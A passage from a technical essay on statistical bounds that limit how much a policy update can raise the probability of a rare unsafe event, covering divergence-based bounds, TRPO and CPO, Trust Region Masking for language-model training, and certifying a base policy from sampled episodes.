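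Mironov also proves that bounds on the per-step Rényi divergence add up when later steps depend on earlier ones. If the per-step divergence of order λ is at most d in every state, then the last factor of R^λ, averaged over the base policy's choice of last action, is at most exp((λ − 1) × d). This holds whatever came before, so the bound can be factored out and the argument repeated for the previous action. Repeating it for all T actions shows that D_λ is at most T × d. Unlike the KL chain rule, this argument uses the worst state at each step, so a large divergence raises the bound just as much in a rarely visited state as in a common one.

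Every order λ above 1 gives a valid bound, and the developer can pick the lowest. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) derives this optimized bound to study how model errors affect the probability of a rare event, such as a queue overflowing. Its formulas look slightly different because it defines the divergence with an extra division by the order. As λ tends to infinity, the exponent tends to 1 and D_λ tends to the logarithm of the largest episode ratio. This gives the maximum-ratio bound, which Dupuis and colleagues call "much cruder" than the optimized one.

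Dupuis and colleagues also interpret the best order λ using a third distribution over episodes. Its probabilities are the new policy's to the power λ times the base policy's to the power 1 − λ, rescaled to add up to 1. When λ is above 1, this distribution exaggerates the change in policy. They show that at the best λ, its KL divergence from the base policy's distribution is ln(1/p0), and the limit on p1 is exp(−D), where D is its KL divergence from the new policy's distribution. At T = 100,000 with p0 = 0.0001, the third distribution describes a robot that hugs the edge with probability 0.1041. Its KL divergence is 9.21 from the base policy's distribution and 5.23 from the new policy's, so the limit on p1 is exp(−5.23), or 0.0053.

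For small changes there is a convenient approximation. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence between two nearby members of a smooth family is proportional to its order, so D_λ is about λK. Putting this into the bound and minimizing over λ gives a best order of √(ln(1/p0)/K), provided K is below ln(1/p0), and

p1 ≲ exp(−(√ln(1/p0) − √K)²).

With p0 = 0.0001 and K = 0.554, this comes to exp(−(3.035 − 0.744)²), or 0.53%, which agrees with the full calculation to two digits.

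The approximation becomes a guarantee for one common kind of robot policy. Suppose the robot draws its steering angle from a normal distribution, and training moves the mean by at most a fixed amount in each state without changing the spread. Then D_λ is exactly λ times the KL divergence in each state, and the formula holds with Tκ in place of K. A shift of 0.01 standard deviations gives κ = 0.00005, so with p0 = 0.0001 the bound stays informative up to about 184,000 decisions. The maximum-ratio theorem gives no bound here, even for one decision, because the ratio of two normal densities with the same spread but different means has no maximum.

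The Rényi bound can also fail for continuous actions. If training widens the steering distribution by 10%, the divergence is finite only for orders below about 5.8. If the new distribution has much heavier tails than the base, the divergence can be infinite at every order above 1. Van Erven and Harremoës give the example of a double-exponential density, exp(−2|x|), measured against a standard normal. The KL divergence here is only about 0.17, so the kl inequality still gives a limit for an episode with a few such decisions.

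### A worked comparison

The table applies each bound to the toy robot's change, made at every decision, with p0 fixed at 0.0001. Because p0 is fixed, the base policy must be much safer per decision in longer episodes.

| Limit on p1 | T = 10 | T = 1,000 | T = 100,000 | T = 1,000,000 | Uninformative from about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, by coupling | 1.0% | 63% | uninformative | uninformative | T = 9,206 |
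| Maximum ratio | 0.011% | uninformative | uninformative | uninformative | T = 926 |
| KL, by Pinsker's inequality | 0.54% | 5.3% | 53% | uninformative | T = 361,000 |
| KL, by solving the kl inequality | 0.022% | 0.25% | 9.4% | 67% | T = 1.66 million |
| Rényi, at the best order | 0.011% | 0.016% | 0.53% | 63% | T = 1.66 million |
| Exact worst case for this change | 0.011% | 0.015% | 0.39% | 35% | never |

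The coupling row is 0.0001 + 1 − 0.999^T. At T = 1,000, 0.999^T is 0.368, so the limit is 0.632. The maximum-ratio row is 0.0001 × 1.01^T. The multiplier 1.01^T is 1.105 after ten decisions and about 21,000 after 1,000, which would put the limit at 2.1.

Both KL rows use K = T × 5.54 × 10⁻⁶, which is 0.0000554, 0.00554, 0.554 and 5.54 at the four horizons. Pinsker's inequality adds √(K/2) to 0.0001. At T = 100,000, the added amount is √0.277 = 0.526. The limit in the next row is the value of p1 at which the unsafe and safe terms add up to K. At the same horizon, p1 = 0.094 gives an unsafe term of 0.094 × ln 940 = 0.643 and a safe term of 0.906 × ln(0.906/0.9999) = −0.089. Their sum is 0.554, which equals K, so the limit is 9.4%.

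The Rényi divergence of the toy change at one decision is ln(0.1 × 1.01^λ + 0.9 × (0.899/0.900)^λ) / (λ − 1). Because the change is the same in every state, the divergence over T decisions is exactly T times this. The best orders λ at the four horizons are about 260, 37, 4.0 and 1.3. At T = 100,000, the best order is 4.04 and the divergence for the whole episode is 2.26, so the limit is (0.0001 × exp(2.26))^(3.04/4.04), or 0.0053.

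In the last row, the unsafe event can be any set of move sequences with a base probability of 0.0001. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the set most likely under the new policy contains the sequences with the highest episode ratio, which here are those with the most edge-hugging moves. Over a million decisions, the base robot hugs the edge about 100,000 times, with a standard deviation of 300, and does so more than about 101,117 times in one episode out of 10,000. The new robot averages 101,000 and passes that count in 35% of episodes. The Rényi limit of 63% is therefore less than twice the true worst case, and it is closer at shorter horizons.

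To keep p1 at or below 1%, a developer can allow 9 decisions with the coupling bound, 35 with Pinsker's inequality, 462 with the maximum ratio, about 6,500 with the kl inequality and about 142,000 with the Rényi bound.

### Why the ranking changes

Over ten decisions, no episode can become more than 1.105 times as likely, so the maximum-ratio bound is close to the true probability and much tighter than the bounds that add to p0. Over 1,000 decisions, one episode becomes 21,000 times as likely, but in that episode the robot hugs the edge at every move, which has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the base policy. An unsafe event with probability 0.0001 must consist almost entirely of less extreme episodes, and the worst such event becomes only about 1.5 times as likely.

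The order λ of the Rényi divergence controls how much weight these extreme episodes get. At high orders, they dominate the average of R^λ, but the exponent on p0, (λ − 1)/λ, is close to 1, so the bound is nearly proportional to p0. Lower orders give extreme episodes less weight but raise p0 to a smaller power, which makes the bound larger. As episodes get longer, reducing the weight of extreme ratios matters more, so the order that gives the smallest bound falls.

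The ranking of the bounds also depends on how training changes the policy. Suppose the base policy takes a fatal action with probability one in a million at each decision, and training raises this to one in a thousand. Over 100 decisions, p0 is 0.0001 and p1 is 9.521%. Total variation per step is 0.000999, and the coupling bound is 9.522%, almost exactly the true value. It is this close because it treats every separation of the two runs as a violation, and here they separate almost only when the new policy takes the fatal action. The kl inequality gives 9.9% and the best Rényi order gives 19%. The maximum ratio is 1,000, so the bound based on it is uninformative from the second decision.

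The Rényi bound does badly in this example because Hölder's inequality ignores the safe episodes. Applying the data-processing inequality to D_λ directly keeps them:

p1^λ × p0^(1−λ) + (1 − p1)^λ × (1 − p0)^(1−λ) ≤ exp((λ − 1) × D_λ).

As λ approaches 1, this bound becomes the kl inequality, so with the best choice of λ it is never worse than that inequality. It lowers the 19% to at most 9.9%, and the toy robot's limit at a million decisions from 63% to about 60%. Since each bound holds on its own, a developer can compute all of them and use the smallest, as Li and colleagues do with their family of bounds.

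### The horizon at which KL runs out

The kl inequality no longer rules out p1 = 1 once K reaches ln(1/p0), because kl(1, p0) = ln(1/p0). The base policy's episode distribution, conditioned on the episode being unsafe, has this same divergence from the unconditioned distribution. With K this large, the new policy could in principle produce only unsafe episodes, in the same proportions as the base policy produces them.

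Dupuis and colleagues reach the same threshold for the Rényi bound. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least K, so once K reaches ln(1/p0), p0 × exp(D_λ) is at least 1 at every such order. The Rényi bound can be much lower than the KL bound before this threshold, but it can't extend the horizon. Beyond the threshold, keeping the safe episodes in the calculation, as above, can still give a limit slightly below 1. For the toy robot, the threshold is 1.66 million decisions. The exact worst-case probability of a violation is about 72% at that point, so both bounds stop being useful a little before a violation becomes nearly certain in the worst case.

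With a per-step limit, the horizon is

T = ln(1/p0) / κ.

The horizon depends on p0 as weakly as in the maximum-ratio theorem, and a base policy ten times as safe adds only 2.3 to the numerator. But the horizon grows much faster as the policy change shrinks. For a small change, κ grows with the square of the change, so halving the toy robot's shift to 0.1005 extends the horizon about fourfold, to 6.6 million decisions. The same halving only doubles the maximum-ratio bound's horizon, from 926 to about 1,850.

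Because of this squaring, the divergence bounds can cover long episodes when the policy changes little, but they quickly stop being useful when it changes a lot. With κ = 0.01 per step, which corresponds to raising the edge-hugging probability from 0.10 to about 0.145, the horizon for p0 = 0.0001 is only 921 decisions.

### Why the direction of KL matters

Suppose the base policy never takes a certain fatal action, so p0 is 0. If the new policy ever took that action, the KL divergence from the new policy to the base policy would be infinite. A finite K therefore keeps the accident impossible over any horizon.

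The divergence from base to new gives no such protection. Suppose the new policy takes the fatal action with probability 0.001 at each decision. It then takes the base policy's only action with probability 0.999, so the divergence from base to new is ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001, per decision and 1.0005 over 1,000 decisions. With p0 = 0, the data-processing inequality gives ln(1/(1 − p1)) ≤ 1.0005, which allows p1 to be as high as 63.2%. The new policy's actual violation probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is also 63.2%.

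The same asymmetry appears when p0 is small but positive. The toy robot's per-step divergences in the two directions are almost equal, but solving the kl inequality at T = 1,000 gives a limit of 0.25% from new to base and 0.60% from base to new. At T = 100,000, the limits are 9.4% and 42%.

The two directions differ because they weight the unsafe episodes differently. Raising the violation probability from 0.01% to 9.4% requires a divergence of at least 0.554 from new to base, because the large log ratio of the unsafe episodes is weighted by 9.4%. From base to new, it requires only 0.098, because the same log ratio is weighted by 0.01% and nearly all of the divergence comes from safe episodes becoming less common. Pinsker's inequality does not capture this difference, because total variation is the same in both directions.

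The more protective direction, from new to base, is harder to measure because it averages over states that the new policy visits. It is also the usual direction of KL penalties in language-model training. To estimate or bound this divergence before deployment, a developer must run the new policy in a simulator, reweight the old data by the episode ratio, or enforce a limit κ in every state, including states that no logged episode has reached. For the divergence from base to new, a developer can use logged base episodes and compute both policies' probabilities at each visited state. Li and colleagues do this over the full vocabulary at each token, using probabilities stored when the older policy generated the text.

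## Trust-region bounds on expected cost

The total variation, KL and Rényi bounds compare the two policies' distributions over whole episodes. Most algorithms that try to keep a policy within limits during training instead use the old policy's data to estimate how an update would change expected reward or cost, and bound the error of that estimate. In this literature, π0 is usually the policy just before the latest update, so each guarantee covers one update, not all further training.

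### The performance-difference lemma

The theory concerns expected cost. If the first violation in an episode has cost 1, everything else has cost 0, and costs are not discounted, then the expected cost equals the probability of a violation. Kushwaha and colleagues mention a convenient way to encode this, in which any violation moves the episode to a failure state that it never leaves.

Let V_t(s) be the probability that the base policy, in safe state s after t decisions, goes on to commit a violation before the episode ends. Let Q_t(s, a) be the same probability if the next action is a and the base policy chooses all later ones. The difference A_t(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s) is called the advantage of a, although here it measures the extra risk of taking a once. The performance-difference lemma is then

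p1 − p0 = sum over t of the average of A_t(s_t, a_t) over episodes of π1,

where steps after a violation count as 0.

We can prove the lemma by following one episode of the new policy and recomputing, after every decision, the probability that the base policy would finish it with a violation. This probability starts at V₀(s₀), which averages p0, and ends at 1 if there was a violation and 0 if there wasn't, which averages p1. The change at each decision, averaged over the environment's random response, is A_t(s_t, a_t). The intermediate values cancel when the changes are added, leaving the final value minus the first, and averaging over episodes gives the lemma. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove the discounted version by the same cancellation and credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002).

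For the toy robot with k decisions left after the current one, hugging the edge has an advantage of 0.018 × 0.998^k and swinging wide has an advantage of −0.002 × 0.998^k. These average to zero under the base policy, by definition, and to 0.00002 × 0.998^k under the new policy, so each decision raises the probability of a violation by about two in 100,000.

### Where the error comes from

The lemma is exact, but it averages over states that the new policy visits, and before deployment the developer has data only on states that the old policy visited. The surrogate keeps the new policy's action probabilities and substitutes the old policy's states. If g_t(s) is the average of A_t(s, a) over the new policy's actions, the surrogate estimate of p1 − p0 is

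sum over t of the average of g_t(s_t) over episodes of π0.

For the toy robot at T = 21, the surrogate predicts a rise of 0.0004035 and the true rise is 0.0004034. The estimate is this accurate because the robot's earlier moves hardly affect its later risk, except by ending the episode.

The surrogate does worse when an accident requires two unusual choices. Suppose a robot falls only if it makes a bad move at both of its two decisions. The base policy makes each bad move with probability 0.01, so p0 is 0.0001. Training raises the probability of each bad move to 0.10, so p1 is 0.01. For each decision, the surrogate multiplies the increase of 0.09 by the base policy's 0.01 probability of a bad move at the other decision. It therefore predicts 0.0001 + 0.0009 + 0.0009 = 0.0019, about a fifth of the true probability. The missing 0.0081 is 0.09², the contribution of episodes in which both decisions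 changed.

Schulman and colleagues explain the error in general by coupling the two policies. The surrogate accounts for the first decision at which the policies disagree but not for later disagreements. The probability of two disagreements in one episode is of order ε², so the error shrinks faster than the policy change does. But a long episode of T decisions has about T²/2 pairs of decisions at which the two disagreements could occur.

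### TRPO and Constrained Policy Optimization

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) grew out of a bound on this error for discounted returns. Let A be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and ε the largest total variation in any state. The new policy's average advantage in a state is then at most 2εA. After t decisions, the coupled runs have separated with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Schulman and colleagues combine these limits at each step, add them up with weights γ^t, and find that the error is at most

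4Aγε² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))],

which they simplify to the larger 4Aγε² / (1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps at which an error can occur, and the other reflects the time the runs have had to separate. With γ = 0.99, the two together come to 10,000. For the toy robot with A = 1, the simplified bound allows an error of about 0.04. The actual change in its discounted violation cost, over an endless episode, is 0.0014.

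Kakade and Langford had proved a similar bound for policies that mix the old policy with another one. The 2015 result extended it to any stochastic policy, including one represented by a neural network. It also yields an algorithm that can never reduce expected reward. Each update maximizes the surrogate minus a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence in any state. But the penalty that the theory requires makes the steps very small, so TRPO replaces it with a limit on the KL divergence. This limit applies to the average over states that the old policy visited, because enforcing a separate limit in every state is impractical.

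The theorem does not cover this algorithm, because the theorem requires the maximum KL divergence over states and the algorithm uses the average. Schulman and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well in their experiments. They also needed a line search, which shortens a proposed step until the surrogate improves and the KL limit holds. Without it, the algorithm occasionally took steps that made the policy perform far worse.

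Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought the theory closer to practice and applied it to safety costs. Their bound replaces the maximum total variation with its average over the old policy's states. If J0 and J1 are the expected discounted costs of the two policies, then

J1 ≤ J0 + surrogate + 2γG/(1 − γ)² × average total variation,

where G is the largest absolute value of g(s) in any state. The developer can estimate the average from logged episodes. G is harder to obtain because it depends on every state, including those that the old policy rarely or never reached.

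Their algorithm, CPO, looks for the update with the highest surrogate reward, subject to two limits: the estimated cost must not exceed a threshold d, and the average KL divergence from new to old must not exceed κ. Pinsker's inequality converts the second limit into one on average total variation, so the true cost after the update is at most

d + √(2κ) × γG / (1 − γ)².

With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and G = 1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 10,000, or about 1,400. This is more than any policy's discounted cost can be, since that cost is at most 100 if every step costs at most 1, and at most 1 if only the first violation costs 1. To reduce the permitted excess to 0.01, the developer would have to limit κ to about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

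G equals 1 in the extreme case where some state goes from certain safety to certain violation. An average KL limit permits this if the old policy seldom visited the state. Enforcing κ = 0.01 in every state would limit G to about 0.07, but the permitted excess would still be about 99.

In experiments, CPO performed far better than this guarantee suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots (a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid) to run in a circle without leaving a safe region, or to gather apples while avoiding bombs. Each update linearized the surrogates around the current policy, solved a small optimization problem and checked the result with a line search. If no permitted step could satisfy the cost limit, the algorithm moved in the direction that reduced cost fastest.

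CPO kept costs close to their limits throughout training. A rival method that gradually adjusts a penalty for cost usually met the limits by the end but exceeded them earlier in training. With a fixed penalty, results were sensitive to the penalty's size. For the ant in the circle task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 led to policies that earned no reward. In most tasks, CPO also had a safety margin, because Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. These results show that the surrogate worked well on these robots, but they concern average cost and don't make the bound of 1,400 a useful limit on p1.

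Recent papers still use this theory. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the bound with the squared maximum total variation and the factor 1/(1 − γ)². *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's surrogates and its limit on average KL divergence.

### Extensions to outage probability and average cost

Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis from expected cost to outage probability, the probability that an episode's total discounted cost exceeds a threshold. Keeping this probability below 10% is equivalent to keeping the 90th percentile of total cost below the threshold. But the performance-difference lemma is about averages, so it doesn't apply directly to a percentile.

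The method adds an artificial cost to each action, chosen so that the expected total of real and artificial costs approximates the percentile. The artificial cost depends on the policy, but for a small update the method reuses the old policy's version. This adds an error of at most a constant times κ/(1 − γ), where κ here limits the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one in every state. The factor κ/(1 − γ) grows only linearly with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), but the bound covers only the error from reusing the artificial cost. Replacing the percentile with an average adds a separate error that does not vanish as the policy change shrinks, so even a very small step has no guarantee of improvement.

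The proofs assume deterministic transitions and a total cost with a smooth, strictly increasing distribution function. A cost of 1 on the first violation does not satisfy the second assumption, because its discounted total can take only the values 0, 1, γ, γ² and so on. The theorem therefore suits accumulated wear or exposure better than a single crash.

Jung and colleagues tested the percentile method on simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching other objects, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A standard method kept the average cost near the threshold of 15, but about 35% of its episodes exceeded that threshold. By the end of training, the percentile method held the outage probability near its targets of 10% and 20%, even in the two environments that choose new goals at random and so violate the assumption of deterministic transitions. The outage figures come from the latest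 100 episodes of each run, so an estimate of a true 10% rate has a standard error of three percentage points.

Another line of work considers the average cost per step of a process that never ends. Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ turns it into an average per step, but the TRPO error bound scaled this way still contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) replaces the discount factor with Kemeny's constant or with a mixing time. Kemeny's constant is the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the process's long-run distribution, and it is the same for every starting state. For a robot that moves between two rooms, the constant is 5 if the robot switches rooms with probability 0.1 at each step, and 500 if that probability is 0.001. The error bound is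 smaller when the process mixes quickly, because an early difference between the policies soon stops mattering.

*Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) derives discounted and average-reward bounds together, and its discounted bound converges to the average-reward one as γ approaches 1. *ACPO* (2023) adds cost constraints and proves a limit on how far one update can violate them.

These bounds remove the dependence on the discount factor, but they are awkward for violation probability. If the robot can never leave the failure state and each step there has a cost of 1, any policy that is certain to fail eventually has a long-run average cost of 1, however rarely it fails in an episode of practical length. Restarting the robot after each episode avoids this, and the average then measures violations per step. Kemeny's constant also grows with the size of the problem, since it is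 at least (n − 1)/2 for a process with n states. If a language model's state is all the text so far, states never recur within a response, so a single response has no useful long-run distribution.

### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues analyze long responses using a finite horizon and no discounting. Their old policy generates the training text, and their new policy is the one that the training software updates. The two can differ even when they are supposed to be identical, because separate programs generate text and compute updates, and they round numbers slightly differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used, and this can move a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. The generating policy may also be several updates out of date.

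The reward for a response lies between 0 and 1. At each token, the surrogate's error is at most twice the largest possible g times the total variation between the two policies' distributions over the preceding text. Using 2ε for the first factor and (t − 1)ε for the second, and adding over tokens, gives the classical bound

2T(T − 1)ε².

If the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is at most κ at every token, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of T(T − 1)κ. With T = 4,096 and κ = 0.0001, the bound is about 1,677.

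The first improvement applies Pinsker's inequality to all the preceding text at once. The shift in that text then grows as √(t − 1) instead of t − 1, and the sum is about (4/3)T^(3/2)κ, or 35. Another bound uses K′, the KL divergence from old to new for the whole response, to limit the shift at every token. This gives 2T√(κK′), which grows linearly with T if κ and K′ stay fixed. With total variation in place of KL, the bound becomes 4Tε times the total variation between whole responses.

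The data-dependent bound starts from the episode ratio, which is the product of all the token ratios. The episode ratio minus 1 equals a sum with one term per token, and each term multiplies the deviation of that token's ratio from 1 by the ratios of the tokens that follow. The bound therefore uses the average total variation at each position instead of the worst case, multiplied by a limit on how much the rest of the response can differ. This bound can be much smaller than the others if large changes occur in only a few contexts.

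The table gives Li and colleagues' results for T = 4,096, κ = 0.0001 and K′ = 0.01. The last column is also based on the assumptions that ε is 0.005 and that the total variation between whole responses is 0.05.

| Bound on the surrogate's error | Growth with T | From KL alone | With total variation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Coupling, with each probability capped at 1 | T at this length | 113.8 | 79.9 |
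| Pinsker on the preceding text | T^(3/2) | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Whole-response divergence | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Data-dependent, in its worst case | depends on the data | 35.0 | 24.7 |

The fall from 35.0 to 8.2 depends on assuming that K′ is 0.01. The per-token limit alone permits a K′ of 0.41, at which the linear formula gives 52, which is worse than 35.

### Average and maximum KL

Every bound in the table uses a maximum over contexts, and Li and colleagues argue that controlling the average is "provably insufficient". They prove this with the earlier example, in which a rare context has a large divergence, so no function of K′ can bound the maximum.

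This proves that the average does not limit the maximum, but K′ is enough to bound the surrogate's error without the maximum. The error is at most the size of the true change plus the size of the predicted change. The true change is at most √(K′/2), or 0.07. The predicted change is at most the sum of the average total variations at all positions, which is at most √(TK′/2), or 4.53, by Pinsker's inequality and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The error is therefore at most 4.60, which is lower than the 8.2 in the table.

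Li and colleagues' criticism of methods that act on single tokens is better supported. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used successor to TRPO, clips each token's ratio to discourage large changes. The clipping is one-sided, so a token with a very large ratio and a negative advantage keeps its full gradient. When the large ratio comes from a numerical error, the update can be large and wrong. Dropping only that token's gradient prevents the bad update but leaves the two policies just as far apart in that context.

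### The masking algorithm

Trust Region Masking excludes whole responses from the update. For each response in a batch, the algorithm computes the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one at every token, and it rejects the response if the largest value exceeds a threshold. The algorithm still divides by the original batch size, so rejecting a response does not give the others more weight. A variant applies a threshold to the average over tokens, and the algorithm can use both criteria together.

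Longer responses are more likely to contain at least one token over the threshold. If each token independently exceeds it with probability 0.0001, the algorithm accepts about 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens and 2% of responses with 40,000. Li and colleagues propose versions based on average deviations, which reduce the bias against long responses but have weaker guarantees.

Masking was tested by training Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The model was scored on AIME25, a set of competition problems, with results averaged over 32 attempts. PPO clipping made training less stable, and the gap between the two policies' log probabilities widened as scores fell. Masking with a maximum threshold of 0.05 or an average threshold of 0.001 kept the gap bounded while scores improved. Looser thresholds of 0.1 for the maximum and 0.002 for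 the average failed separately but worked together.

These experiments support masking as a way to stabilize training. They don't test the error bound, because the successful maximum threshold was 500 times the κ in the worked example. With κ = 0.05, the T^(3/2) bound exceeds 1 from the seventh token onward. They also measured mathematical performance, not how often unsafe events occurred.

### Is the guarantee informative?

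Li and colleagues say that masking enables "the first non-vacuous monotonic improvement guarantees" for long responses. Expected reward is guaranteed to rise if the surrogate exceeds the error bound. In their example, the smallest error bound is 4.1, but the reward can never change by more than 1, so the surrogate would have to predict an improvement more than four times the largest possible one.

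Li and colleagues limit g to 2ε because an advantage lies between −1 and 1. A tighter limit of ε holds because g is also the difference between two averages of Q, which lies between 0 and 1. This halves the bound from 4.1 to about 2.05, which is still above 1 and so too large to be useful.

The bounds are informative for shorter responses or smaller changes. With κ = 0.0001, the classical bound reaches 1 at about 100 tokens and the T^(3/2) bound at about 380. At 4,096 tokens, the data-dependent bound falls below 1 if the average total variation per token is below about 0.0002, 1/25 of the assumed maximum. The average might be that low when the only differences come from rounding, but it is higher in the published example.

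The error bound also requires the KL limit to hold in every context the policies can reach, but masking checks only contexts in the sampled responses, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Masking removes nothing if the limit holds everywhere, but if it fails anywhere, the error bound no longer applies, and even a very low rejection rate doesn't ensure that the masked surrogate is close to the full one. They recommend using the acceptance rate to check the assumption and keeping that rate above 70%.

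That check can refute the assumption but can't prove it. If none of 1,000 independent responses exceeds the threshold, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the old policy's responses exceed it. The unsafe contexts may fall within that 0.3%. The developer also runs the check before the update, so it doesn't cover the updated policy.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound without the global assumption. It starts with the predicted improvement and subtracts the rejection rate, the total variation between whole responses, and an error term for the accepted responses. At an acceptance rate of 70%, the rejection rate alone lowers the bound by 0.3 of the reward range. If the developer accepts responses according to their token ratios, the error term can grow exponentially with response length.

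### Surrogate error and the change in an event's probability

The error bound of 4.1 limits how wrong a prediction about the new policy can be, not how much the policy's behavior can change. In the same example, the total variation between whole responses is 0.05, so no event's probability can change by more than 0.05. If the unsafe event is a response containing a dangerous instruction, p1 is at most p0 + 0.05. Li and colleagues use this property to bound the new policy's probability of producing a rejected response.

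The direct limit is smaller because it doesn't involve the surrogate. The linear error bound is 4Tε times the total variation between whole responses. In the example, 4Tε is about 82. Once T exceeds 1/(4ε), which is 50 tokens here, the error bound is larger than the largest possible change.

For rare events, the KL divergence gives an even lower limit. With p0 = 0.0001 and K′ = 0.01, the kl inequality in the old-to-new direction limits p1 to about 1.05%, compared with 5.01% from total variation. Both limits need a reliable value for the divergence of whole responses, which a threshold on individual tokens doesn't provide.

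Training algorithms still need the surrogate to choose between updates, because a limit on the size of a change does not give its direction. With a total variation of 0.05, the reward could rise or fall by 0.05. The surrogate can also improve a safety bound when episodes are short and changes are small. For the toy robot at T = 21, the surrogate's predicted rise is 0.0004, and the classical error bound is 2 × 21 × 20 × 0.001², or 0.00084. If the developer knows p0 and the surrogate exactly, p1 is at most 0.0424. The maximum-ratio theorem gives a bound of 0.0507, and the true value is 0.0416.

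## Measuring the base policy and predicting the new one from its data

All of these bounds depend on p0, which a developer can only estimate from a finite number of episodes. The developer can also use the same episodes to learn about the new policy, by computing how much more or less likely each one would have been under π1.

### Certifying the base policy

Cloete and colleagues certify their base policy with the scenario approach, a method from optimization under uncertainty that uses sampled cases to bound the chance that a new case breaks a requirement. For a fixed policy, this means counting violations in sampled episodes. Suppose the developer runs N independent episodes of π0 and sees no violation. If p0 were above some limit u, the chance of N episodes without a violation would be below (1 − u)^N. The developer can therefore claim with confidence 1 − (1 − u)^N that p0 is at most u.

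Let η be the accepted chance of a false certificate. If N episodes produce no violations, solving (1 − u)^N = η gives an upper limit u on p0 of about ln(1/η)/N. With N = 10,000 and η at one in ten million, we can certify only that p0 is at most 0.0016. Raising η to 5% lowers the limit to 0.0003. Halving the limit at a fixed η takes twice as many episodes.

If k of the N episodes contain a violation, u is the value at which k or fewer violations would have probability η:

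η = sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of N. Ten violations in 10,000 episodes give a limit of 0.0038, nearly four times the observed rate.

Both versions assume that episodes start from the same distribution as in deployment and that the developer fixed π0 and N before sampling. The stated confidence doesn't hold if the developer keeps sampling until the count looks good.

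### How a long horizon multiplies the episodes needed

By the maximum-ratio theorem, a certified limit of u on p0 gives a limit of u × α^T on p1. With α = 1.01 and T = 1,000, α^T is about 21,000. To certify this way that p1 is at most 0.01, the developer must certify that p0 is at most about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, which takes roughly 34 million clean episodes at the same η. Testing the new policy directly would take about 1,600 clean episodes.

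The base policy must also be much safer than its certified bound. A policy with a p0 of 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ would commit about 16 violations in 34 million episodes and fail the test. A policy needs a p0 of about one in 50 million to have an even chance of passing.

Most of this burden comes from the choice of bound. For the toy robot's shift from 0.10 to 0.101, the Rényi bound guarantees that p1 is at most 0.01 over 1,000 decisions if p0 is at most 0.0071. The developer can certify that p0 is this low with about 2,250 clean episodes. However, the developer must also know a limit on the Rényi divergence in every state, and a ratio limit of 1.01 alone doesn't imply a limit as small as the one used here.

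### Reweighting base episodes

Importance weighting estimates p1 directly from the base policy's episodes. The developer scores each episode 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, multiplies the score by the episode ratio R, and averages the results. On average, this estimate equals p1.

Variation in R is a problem because, although R always averages 1 over base episodes, a few episodes with very large ratios can supply most of that average, and a sample may contain none of them. A common measure of how much this hurts the estimate is the effective sample size, N divided by the average of R². The average of R² is exp(D_2), where D_2 is the whole-episode Rényi divergence of order 2, so the usable fraction of the sample is exp(−D_2).

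When the policy change is the same at every decision, D_2 grows in proportion to T, so the usable fraction of the sample shrinks exponentially. For the toy robot, D_2 is 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ per decision. The usable fraction is 99% at T = 1,000, 33% at T = 100,000 and about 0.0015% at T = 1,000,000, where 10,000 episodes give an effective sample of less than one episode. The fraction shrinks much faster when the policy change is larger. If training raises the probability of hugging the edge from 0.10 to 0.145, the fraction is about 1% after 200 decisions and two parts in ten billion after 1,000.

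Even a large effective sample can give a poor estimate of a rare event's probability. With p0 = 0.0001, 10,000 base episodes contain one violation on average, but 37% of such samples contain none, and the weighted estimate is then zero whatever the weights. At T = 1,000,000, the toy robot's p1 could be as high as 35% with the same p0. In that worst case, any violation in the sample has a weight of at least about 900, so the estimate is either zero or at least about 9%.

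### Confidence limits from weighted episodes

High-confidence off-policy evaluation puts a confidence limit on the weighted estimate ("off-policy" means that another policy produced the data). *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) credits Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh with introducing this approach to policy improvement in 2015. The approach uses concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true mean. Later "Seldonian" algorithms return a new policy only if the data show with high confidence that it meets the user's requirement.

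Concentration inequalities depend on the range of the weights, and an episode's weight can be as large as α^T. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) studies two ways of handling large weights. The paper considers a classifier applied to a new population, such as a fraud detector used in a new region, but the same mathematics applies to a changed policy.

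In the older method, rejection sampling, the developer keeps each base episode with probability R/α^T, and the remaining episodes have exactly the new policy's distribution. Of N base episodes, N/α^T remain on average. At α = 1.01 and T = 1,000, 34 million episodes leave about 1,600, the number that a direct test needs.

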